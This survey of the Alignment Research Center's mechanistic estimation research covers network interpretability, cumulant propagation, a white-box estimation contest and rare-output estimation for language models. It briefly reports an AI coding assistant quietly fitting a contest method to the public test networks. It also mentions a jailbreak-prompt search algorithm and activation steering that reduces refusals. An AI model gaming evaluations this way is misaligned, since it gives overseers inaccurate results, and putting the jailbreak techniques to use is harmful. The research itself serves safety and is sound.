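Neurons 6 and 7 build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the record. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the record. With the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 2.0, the four neurons would take these values:

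| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, 0.3 is 0.9 below the record of 1.2. Without the 1.2, the record would be 0.5, and 0.3 would be only 0.2 below it. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number that came two places earlier.

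A "leave-one-out" maximum is the largest number that remains after one is left out. These maxima help with the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

A person now has a clear and largely correct explanation of part of the network, and a working hand-built network based on it. But the explanation doesn't give the trained network's accuracy. Anyone who took the hand-built network as a description of the trained one would expect an error rate of 1%, but the real rate is 4.7%.

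This explanation covers only five of the sixteen neurons, and most of the other eleven have dense connections that don't reduce to a few ones and zeros. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built version, which is a larger network. ARC's descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more in the more complicated neurons. These limits don't make the running-maximum description wrong, because recognizing what a neuron computes takes much less information than predicting how often the whole network fails.

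A reader ran into the same problem in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. Their formula describes neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounts for 99.2% of the variance in those neurons' outputs, but the remaining 0.8% corresponds to a typical error of about 9% of the outputs' standard deviation, which could easily change the network's answer when two numbers are close. The reader called the result "far from a complete explanation" by ARC's standards.

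Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the two largest is set to zero, so the errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that the network's internal state moves along a spiral as it processes the numbers, and that the position on the spiral indicates how long ago a number appeared. A smaller shift in the state distinguishes cases where the largest number came first from cases where the second-largest did. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, which suggests that an account of five neurons could not be enough.

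Someone replied and asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy and to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane posted further analysis but wasn't sure it followed the brief.

### The open challenge

ARC has issued a public challenge to design a method that mechanistically estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy and matches sampling. As with the smaller network, entrants can test a method with little compute on noisy copies of the weights. Retraining the network from different random seeds would provide a stricter test. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough, even though it thinks matching sampling is easier than full understanding.

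No public solution seems to have appeared. In August 2026 a commenter under *Returning to ARC* claimed to have computed the network's accuracy exactly from its weights, which is more than the challenge asks. The commenter posted a summary by an AI model but kept the code private, citing possible misuse. According to the summary, the network errs only when two numbers of adjacent rank are too close for it to separate, and adding up these cases gives an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the same as sampling.

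That perfect agreement is a reason for doubt. Sampling has random error, and measuring the accuracy to six decimal places would take more than a hundred billion runs. More likely, both figures came from the same runs. In that case, the method sorted the observed errors into categories and added them up again. This would always give the right total, but it would not be a mechanistic estimate. The private code might show otherwise. Even so, one exact figure for one network wouldn't meet the challenge, which is about average error for a given amount of computing.

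In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet explain "even the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He was presumably thinking of a general method, since ARC had already worked through the ten-weight network by hand. ARC expects that a solution for the 432-weight network would have to combine features like the running maximum with the piece-by-piece calculation that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to produce most of it. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes ARC's success with random networks as part of the "base case" of an argument by induction, and trained networks as the much harder next step.

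## Estimating the average output of random networks without running them

An estimator needs no advice for a network with random weights, so the only problem is calculation. In May 2026 ARC solved part of this problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and four ARC colleagues, describes an algorithm that calculates such a network's average output from its weights, often more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC then held a public contest on the problem, and most of the strong published entries ran the network, as sampling does.

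### Following a distribution through the layers

Each network has $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, where $n$ is the width and $L$ the depth. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs for one particular network. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over all possible weights, which describes a whole family of networks rather than a particular one.

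Sampling sends inputs through the network one at a time. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, sends a description of all the inputs through at once. The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Their definition comes from averages of products:

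$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j]=\kappa_i\kappa_j+\kappa_{ij},$$
$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_jX_k]=\kappa_i\kappa_j\kappa_k+\kappa_i\kappa_{jk}+\kappa_j\kappa_{ik}+\kappa_k\kappa_{ij}+\kappa_{ijk}.$$

Each new cumulant is whatever remains of the average on the left once the lower-order terms are subtracted.

The user picks a highest order $K$, and the algorithm then repeats two steps for each layer:

1. **Multiply by the weights.** Each neuron receives a weighted sum, and the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms. If $W$ is the layer's table of weights, the means change from $\mu$ to $W\mu$ and the covariances from $\Sigma$ to $W\Sigma W^\top$. Higher orders follow the same pattern.
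2. **Apply ReLU.** Here the algorithm has to approximate. With $K=2$, it treats the sum reaching each neuron as Gaussian, with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ from the first step. The neuron's average output is then $m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\varphi(m/s)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point. With a larger $K$, the algorithm adds correction terms for the third and higher cumulants.

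The algorithm uses the means after the last layer as its estimate. It treats cumulants above order $K$ as zero, except for a few that it needs for accuracy. This is the presumption of independence again, since it ignores any dependence that the tracked cumulants don't capture.

For $K=2$, the whole procedure takes about fifteen lines of pseudocode, which a person can check. Nobody would read its intermediate values, because at width 256 and $K=3$ each layer has 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants.

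### Two neurons by hand

A very small network shows where the approximation goes wrong. Two neurons receive $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.6, and a third neuron outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

After the first ReLU, each of the two neurons has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and a variance of $1/2-1/(2\pi)\approx0.341$. Their covariance is about 0.180. The difference between them therefore has a mean of zero, a variance of $2(0.341-0.180)\approx0.322$ and a standard deviation of 0.568. If that difference were Gaussian, its average after the last ReLU would be $0.568/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.227$.

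The true average, 0.178, can be calculated exactly in this case. The distance between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is the distance between their positive parts plus the distance between their negative parts, and by symmetry these two distances are equal on average. Since $z_1-z_2$ is Gaussian with variance $2-2\times0.6=0.8$, its average absolute value is $\sqrt{0.8}\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.714$, so the positive parts are 0.357 apart on average. The last ReLU's output is nonzero only when the first positive part is larger, and those cases contribute half of the 0.357, or about 0.178.

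The Gaussian answer is 27% too high because the difference is far from Gaussian. Both neurons are off on 35% of inputs, which makes the difference zero. A distribution with a spike in the middle must have longer tails than a Gaussian to have the same variance. The third cumulant doesn't reflect this shape, because swapping the two neurons flips the sign of the difference, which makes every odd cumulant zero. The fourth cumulant is 0.221, and including it lowers the estimate to 0.206. The sixth and higher cumulants account for the remaining error.

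| What the estimate uses | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 |
| Covariances too, by ARC's fast approximation | 0.246 |
| Covariances too, calculated exactly | 0.227 |
| The fourth cumulant as well | 0.206 |
| True average | 0.178 |

Sampling does as well as the estimate of 0.227 with only about 56 runs, so cumulant propagation is a waste of effort on a network this small.

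### Why width helps

In the example, the last neuron adds up only two terms. Sums of many terms are much closer to Gaussian. If the last neuron added up 128 independent pairs like this one, scaled to keep the same overall variance, the Gaussian answer would be about 0.07% too high.

Neurons in a real layer aren't independent, because they share inputs, but the covariance between two different neurons is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/16 at width 256. This justifies the fast approximation in the table, which keeps only the first term of an infinite series for each covariance after the ReLU. For two standard Gaussians with a correlation of 1/16, dropping the later terms loses about 2% of the covariance. For a neuron paired with itself, where the correlation is 1, dropping them would lose 27% of the variance. ARC's algorithm therefore calculates variances separately and exactly, and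 does something similar for higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once.

The method fails without this refinement. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed it and a related one for odd $K$, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. ARC had published a version of cumulant propagation in 2022, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the later discovery of these details to the decision to judge estimators against sampling, which provided a definite target.

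With the refinements, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations and gives a squared error of about $1/n^K$. One run of the network takes about $n^2$ operations, so a sampler could do $n^{K-1}$ runs with the same number of operations and would have a squared error of about $1/n^{K-1}$, which is worse by a factor of $n$. But $K$ has to be a whole number, so getting an error slightly below $1/n^K$ requires tracking cumulants up to order $K+1$. In this worst case, the basic algorithm only matches sampling.

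A "factorized" version does better by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, which saves another factor of $n$ when $K$ is at least 3. ARC's main theorem says that for squared errors $\varepsilon^2$ of about $1/n^2$ or smaller, this version takes time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \Theta\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ for sampling.}$$

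It is faster by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but ARC expects the proof to extend to it. The proof also guarantees accuracy only on average over random weights.

### What the experiments found

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each network, they treated the average over about 17 billion sample runs as the true average. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as individual additions and multiplications.

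With four hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. The advantage was around a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight the method did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4.

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as depth increases because each layer starts from the previous layer's approximations, whereas a sampler's error doesn't grow with depth. ARC conjectures that the squared error of cumulant propagation is at most about $(L/n)^K$ times a constant, and the measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 8 when $K=3$, and estimates for a deep, narrow network can get worse as $K$ rises.

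The method also compares better with sampling when measured by operation count than by running time. In practice it was often slower than sampling, because ARC's code spent most of its time on a small, inefficient part of the calculation. ARC expects better programming to fix this, which seems likely, but the published code does not yet save time on the deeper networks.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

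The experiment on rare events matters more for safety. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. They compared cumulant propagation at $K=3$ with 5,695 sample runs, which took about as much compute.

A sampler with that many runs is nearly useless for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, or roughly two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly ten thousand times lower. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

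One low-compute alternative was to measure the mean and variance of the threshold's input by sampling, then read the rare probability off a bell curve with those values. It did worse, mostly because it ignored the third cumulant, which reflects the distribution's skewness. An approximation that ignores skewness can be fine for averages but badly wrong in the tail. By a rough calculation, giving a bell curve a slight skewness of 0.1 changes the chance of landing above the mean by only about 1%, but raises the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above it by about 44%.

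This is the best evidence so far that ARC's approach can do what sampling can't. But the rare event here is a large value at one neuron, without an intention or hidden trigger causing it. Random networks also have no structure that would make such events much more likely than the low-order cumulants imply.

### Training on the estimate

Since the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a training algorithm can lower it step by step, as it would an ordinary measured loss. ARC calls this mechanistic training, and its plan to train models against an estimated catastrophe rate depends on it, because the method could make a rare disaster less likely without producing an example of one.

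ARC tried this on a small distillation task, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. The teacher was a random network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the student's layers had 8. To estimate how much their outputs differed, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues treated the two as one wider network that receives the same input twice, and propagated means and covariances through it. They compared this method with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much compute per step.

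The student did learn, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. ARC suggests two reasons. First, its estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights become less random with each step. Second, the mechanistic estimate is biased, and if the bias persists from step to step, it can keep pushing the student in the wrong direction. An estimate from a random batch has noise that the mechanistic estimate lacks, but this noise is new each time and tends to cancel over 256 steps. The bias was harmless here, but the same problem could be dangerous when training a model against a faulty estimate of its catastrophe rate. The experiment was a proof of concept and did not test the more important claim that mechanistic training would make a rare disaster rarer.

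### What changes once a network is trained

Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order cumulants capture nearly everything, but training can make that false. For example, a network might learn to switch a neuron on when exactly one of two others is on. Any two of these three neurons can be statistically unrelated, so all their covariances are zero and the connection appears only in a third-order cumulant. If a neuron depends in the same way on nine others, the connection appears only in a tenth-order cumulant. A layer of 256 neurons has about 400 quadrillion tenth-order cumulants, which is too many to track.

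Advice would specify which few things the estimator should track. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that this advice could be a more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. The estimator could then treat the trained network as a random network from that distribution. ARC already knows that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The relevant structure might then be in the scrambled result and not in the weights.

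The inputs would also change. Nobody can write down a formula for the messages people send to a chatbot, so their distribution has to come from data. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview allows this because no training process has shaped the data to fool anyone. One would use samples to learn about the inputs, then calculate what the model does with them. In a simple case, the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact zero, and the model is a single ReLU. Averaging the ReLU's output over $T$ samples gives an expected squared error of $0.34/T$. Using the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs, then calculating the average output from that estimate, gives about $0.25/T$. The gain is small, and ARC had spent very little time on harder cases.

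### A contest that allowed any method

ARC was "very confident" that others could improve its algorithms, especially for deep networks. It set up a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, and offered at least $150,000 in prizes. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The rules still allowed any method, because ARC ultimately wants whichever works best.

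In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates every neuron's average output, although only the estimates for the last layer are scored. A library named flopscope counts the program's operations, so a faster computer is no advantage. If an entry exceeds the operation limit on a network, all its estimates for that network are replaced with zeros. Entrants could use language models as much as they liked.

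In Phase 1 the score for each network was

$$\text{squared error}\times\max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{computing used}}{\text{budget}}\right),$$

and the lowest average won. A method that used a tenth of the budget or less could therefore have ten times the error of one that used all of it and still tie. For plain sampling the trade makes no difference until it reaches that floor, because halving the runs doubles the expected error and halves the multiplier.

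| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in FLOPs | $2.72\times10^{11}$ | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |
| Plain runs this pays for, roughly | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026 with networks four times deeper than in the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The added depth favored sampling, because ARC conjectures that the error of cumulant propagation depends on depth divided by width. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1, compared with 1/64 in the four-layer experiment where ARC's method had done so well.

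The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2, returning the ratio of depth to width to exactly 1/64. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and that the new shape would make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change is a reasonable way to get more ideas about mechanistic estimation, but a win for propagation in Phase 2 wouldn't show that it can beat sampling on networks shaped like those in Phase 1, where it lost.

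Phase 2 closed on 17 October. No official results for either phase seem to have appeared by early December, so the scores below come from the public leaderboard and the entrants' own reports. The final ranking depends on a new set of networks.

### The inputs that beat the calculation

Many strong Phase 1 entries used quasi-Monte Carlo, running the network on evenly spread inputs to avoid the gaps and clumps that random inputs leave by chance. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one typical entry as static and network-independent.

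The entry uses the fact that these networks have only weights and ReLUs, so doubling an input doubles the output. Only the input's direction needs testing, and a formula can account for its length. The entry tests a fixed set of directions in 256-dimensional space, spread so evenly that they give the exact average for any polynomial up to the fifth degree. The set has 66,048 points, made up of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups are equally far from perpendicular. The squared error was $2.4\times10^{-7}$, compared with $6.5\times10^{-7}$ for plain random sampling.

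jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed dozens of write-ups with help from a language model. The survey is unofficial, but it gives a useful picture of what people tried. Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions. Many entrants also saved computing by running a small pilot sample first and then skipping neurons that never came on in it.

Entries that avoided sampling did much worse. Team Puffi, which built on ARC's algorithm, reports a score of about $1.65\times10^{-6}$ for its sampling-free entry in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, and admits that this isn't great. Its other entry ran the network and used a calculated correction to improve the result. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, combined propagation with learned corrections trained on 499,000 random networks.

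| Phase 1 method | Runs the network? | Squared error ($\times10^{-7}$) | Score ($\times10^{-7}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | Yes | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's fixed directions | Yes | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi's directions with a correction | Yes | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Team Puffi's propagation | No | 27 | 17 |
| Pepper's propagation | No | 150 | 20 |

The contest's central question was whether a method using only the weights could beat sampling, and Pepper's answer for these networks was "no, not yet". His main obstacle was that the next step up, tracking all the third-order cumulants exactly, would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole budget. He replaced them with a smaller table that captured only about half of the variation he needed. Sampling has no such steps, since a bigger budget always allows more runs. jamesrahenry found that simple propagation and plain sampling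 did about equally well on networks of this shape at a budget of only 512 runs.

Pepper also tested his method with the true means and second moments supplied at every layer, and it beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7 for the same amount of arithmetic. A reasonably small description can therefore hold enough information to beat quasi-Monte Carlo, but nobody has published an efficient enough way to calculate that information from the weights.

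In Phase 2, at least one entrant combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an answer that is 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling, with a score about 25% better than its baseline. Both figures are what one would expect if the two methods' errors are unrelated and propagation's squared error is a third of sampling's, because the best mixture would then be exactly 75 to 25 and would reduce propagation's squared error by a quarter. If so, propagation was already more accurate than sampling on the wider networks.

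### What an accurate score leaves out

The fixed directions would be the same for any network of the same width. They work because of geometry and because doubling the input doubles the output, not because of what a particular network does with its inputs. The entries did what the contest asked, but their accuracy is limited evidence about safety. An average depends mostly on ordinary inputs, so 66,048 of them can be enough to estimate it accurately and still miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion.

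An entrant who deletes a neuron because it stayed off in 1,024 pilot runs assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, an assumption that ARC's definition of "mechanistic" rules out. If the neuron detected a rare trigger, deleting it would remove the trigger's effect from the calculation but hardly change the score. Even in these random networks, such pruning has a limit. jamesrahenry reports that one entrant, ely2sh, could safely drop neurons that came on fewer than eight times in the pilot, but that raising the threshold to sixteen doubled the error.

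Avoiding sampling doesn't guarantee understanding either. Pepper built his estimator around a learned component that used 61% of its compute. After Phase 1 closed, he found that switching it off changed the error by 0.02%, and that deleting it would have improved his score by almost a quarter. Other parts of his method compensated for one another's mistakes, so supplying the true second moments to the trained version made its answer worse. Another entrant found the same thing in a different estimator, where correcting one set of variances made the error 8.5 times larger, according to jamesrahenry. An estimator like that is accurate on the networks its designer tuned it for, but there is little reason to trust it on others.

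Some scores may not have involved estimation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner points out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones. A program that detected the public networks might behave this way. The rules allowed data files, so an entry could in principle contain stored answers. AIcrowd replied that it used 50 private networks to watch for such differences. jamesrahenry reports that a later rescoring removed the top two public entries, and that no published technique explains the score of the entry that then took first place. Another team learned only through a second model's audit that its AI coding assistant had been fitting its method to the public networks.

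Testing entries on new networks will expose stored answers, but it won't distinguish a mechanistic method from a good sampler, or from a method whose errors happen to cancel on random networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) addressed this by offering separate prizes for ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC's researchers will award these at their own discretion, probably starting with the technical write-ups of the highest-scoring entries. They are less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimized by a language model, although they welcome model-written code that people can decipher. ARC therefore wants to be able to read the estimator, even though it is willing to accept an explanation that nobody can read.

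It would have preferred a formal test. For about six months ARC worked on a stronger conjecture, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December. If a sampler's squared error after $N$ runs is $v/N$, then adding up its errors for every budget gives

$$v\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots\right),$$

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. This would require it to beat sampling only slightly, by a logarithmic factor, but the requirement involves no vague words. ARC hoped that AI systems could then find mechanistic estimators simply by searching for estimators that meet it.

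ARC found such estimators for several problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, and it makes the main conjecture very likely false. Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. They also note that the wrong methods would have passed the test, because quasi-Monte Carlo often beats random sampling in this way without being mechanistic. ARC still sometimes gives the test to AI systems as a rough guide, but it can't replace a person examining how the estimator works.

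## Rare outputs of small language models

Before ARC turned to random networks, it tried to estimate the probability of rare events in trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often a small model outputs a particular token when this happens on fewer than one input in 100,000. In that paper's tests, the best methods found inputs that cause the rare output, and a person can read those inputs. ARC still prefers methods that return only a number, and a 2026 reanalysis ranked those methods higher.

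### Estimating what tests never show

ARC calls the task low probability estimation. The aim is to estimate how often a catastrophe detector would return 1 when this happens too rarely to measure by sampling.

Developers might want to make a failure less likely even if they have never seen it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that a model may handle far more inputs after release than in training, so a failure too rare to show up in training could still happen. The inputs may also change, perhaps because someone is attacking the model, and a rare failure could then become common. The center plans to estimate the probability of such a failure and train the model to lower that estimate.

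### A harmless stand-in for catastrophe

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. These models give each of about 48,000 tokens a score, called a logit, and output the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model output a token they had chosen, such as "tree".

The inputs came from eight distributions that pick each token independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters. Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation.

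For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but gave each method a computing budget of only about 65,000 runs. With that budget, plain sampling has a 48% chance of producing a one-in-100,000 output at least once, and a 0.007% chance for a one-in-a-billion output.

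The score for each estimate depends on $r$, the true probability divided by the estimate:

$$r-\ln r-1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c+b$, choosing the three constants to fit the true probabilities. This could turn a zero into a small positive estimate.

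### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution $q$, under which the rare output is more common than under the original distribution $p$. It corrects for the change by giving each input a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target $t$ and 0 if it doesn't.

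Suppose an input has three tokens, each of which is an exclamation mark with probability 1/100, and the model outputs "tree" only when all three are. The true probability is one in a million. Now draw inputs in which each token is an exclamation mark half the time. One input in eight produces "tree", and each of these successes has a weight of

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3=0.000008.$$

A batch of 800 inputs should contain about 100 successes, so the estimate is $100\times0.000008/800$, or one in a million. It is typically off by about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than 100 million runs to be as accurate.

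The method goes wrong when $q$ favours only some of the inputs that produce the rare output. Suppose three question marks also produce "tree" and are just as likely as three exclamation marks, so the true probability is two in a million. If the other tokens keep their relative frequencies, three question marks turn up only once in about eight million draws from $q$. A batch of 800 will almost certainly miss them and give an estimate that is half the true value. The rare batch that contains them will give an estimate nearly 5,000 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a developer who runs the method once will probably get one that is too low.

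Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers. ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) still picks each token independently. Gradients indicate how a change in the input would affect the logits, and ITGIS uses them to find tokens that tend to raise the target's logit, then picks those tokens more often. It works badly if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, because neither token helps by itself.

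Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes whole inputs into account. It takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the method for choosing each change from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that jailbreak a model.

### Extrapolating from ordinary runs

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs rather than searching for one that produces the target. It records the logits or the activations (the values that the neurons compute), fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target.

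The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. If this shortfall averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be five standard deviations below average for the target to have the highest logit. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is about three in ten million.

Wu and Hilton's better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the activations from just before the model computes its logits:

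1. Run the model on $n$ inputs and record the list of activations for each.
2. Split each list into two parts that add up to it. One part lies along a direction that favours the target, and the other contains everything else. The method chooses the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Treat the parts as independent and combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial lists.
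4. Return the proportion of these lists that would make the model output the target.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each part will be large about 6.6 times, but the two will probably never be large in the same run. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 successes among 4.3 billion artificial lists, or one in 100 million. A sorting trick finds this proportion without building all the lists.

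This is the same multiplication as in ARC's example of three independent conditions, and it has the same weakness. The estimate may be badly wrong if the two parts are uncorrelated but still depend on each other. The method is also barely mechanistic, because its information about both parts comes from samples and it doesn't use the model's earlier layers. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says that the methods ARC hopes for would use those layers much more.

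### A ranking that depends on the scoring

Both families of methods beat plain sampling, which after the adjustment amounts to guessing the same probability for every token. The bell-curve method barely beat it, QLD did clearly better, and both importance samplers did better still. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where ARC thinks interactions between tokens matter more. Stronger importance samplers might have widened this lead, but ARC didn't try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

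Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment relies on true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They compared the methods' unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that had made its results worse. With roughly equal penalties for estimates that are too high and too low, the average scores were as follows (lower is better):

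| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The importance samplers did badly because they often found no input that produced the target, and so returned zero. The size of the gap depends on how heavily the score penalizes a zero, and Parulekar and Liu had to choose that penalty. But a heavy penalty seems right for a safety judgement, because a developer might take a zero as a sign that the model is safe. The 2026 comparison is therefore a better guide to what a developer would get from these methods, although the 2024 ranking still holds for estimates that someone has already corrected.

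The last row is Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, which reaches the rare output in stages. It starts with 2,000 lists of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these to make 2,000 again, then varies the copies at random under a fitted distribution, without letting any move further from the target than that stage's cutoff. It repeats this until the lists produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the proportions kept at each stage. At 40% per stage, a one-in-a-billion output takes about 23 stages.

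The new method takes three to seven times as long as the importance samplers and several hundred times as long as QLD. Its advantage over QLD also depends on the scoring. QLD tends to overestimate, so it scores better when underestimates are penalized more heavily. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four successes, so the measured "true" probability is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, their method no longer beat QLD on all three models.

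### What an example adds to a number

When an importance sampler finds an input, anyone can check it by running the model on it, as with a backdoor trigger. If the model fails on that input, this is strong evidence that the failure is possible, but it does little to explain why the failure happens, especially when the input is a string of random characters.

A reader also learns little from it about how often the failure happens. A particular string of 40 random hexadecimal characters has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, so a one-in-a-billion failure must have an enormous number of triggers. A person can check a few of them, but still has to trust that the program sampled them fairly.

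Activation extrapolation doesn't allow even this check. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method may arrive at activations that no text could produce. The estimate also depends on what they assume about the tails of the activations. They tested the method on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When they assumed bell-curve tails, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 8% when they assumed the heavier tails they normally use. Standard checks on the random search looked normal even in runs whose estimates were far too low, so a developer who didn't know the true probabilities would have had no warning. Parulekar and Liu don't regard the estimates as a safety certificate and recommend combining them with tests on real inputs.

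Importance sampling has since worked on much larger models, for a slightly different problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and estimated how often a model's randomly sampled replies were harmful. They created an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled replies from that version and reweighted them to match the original. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

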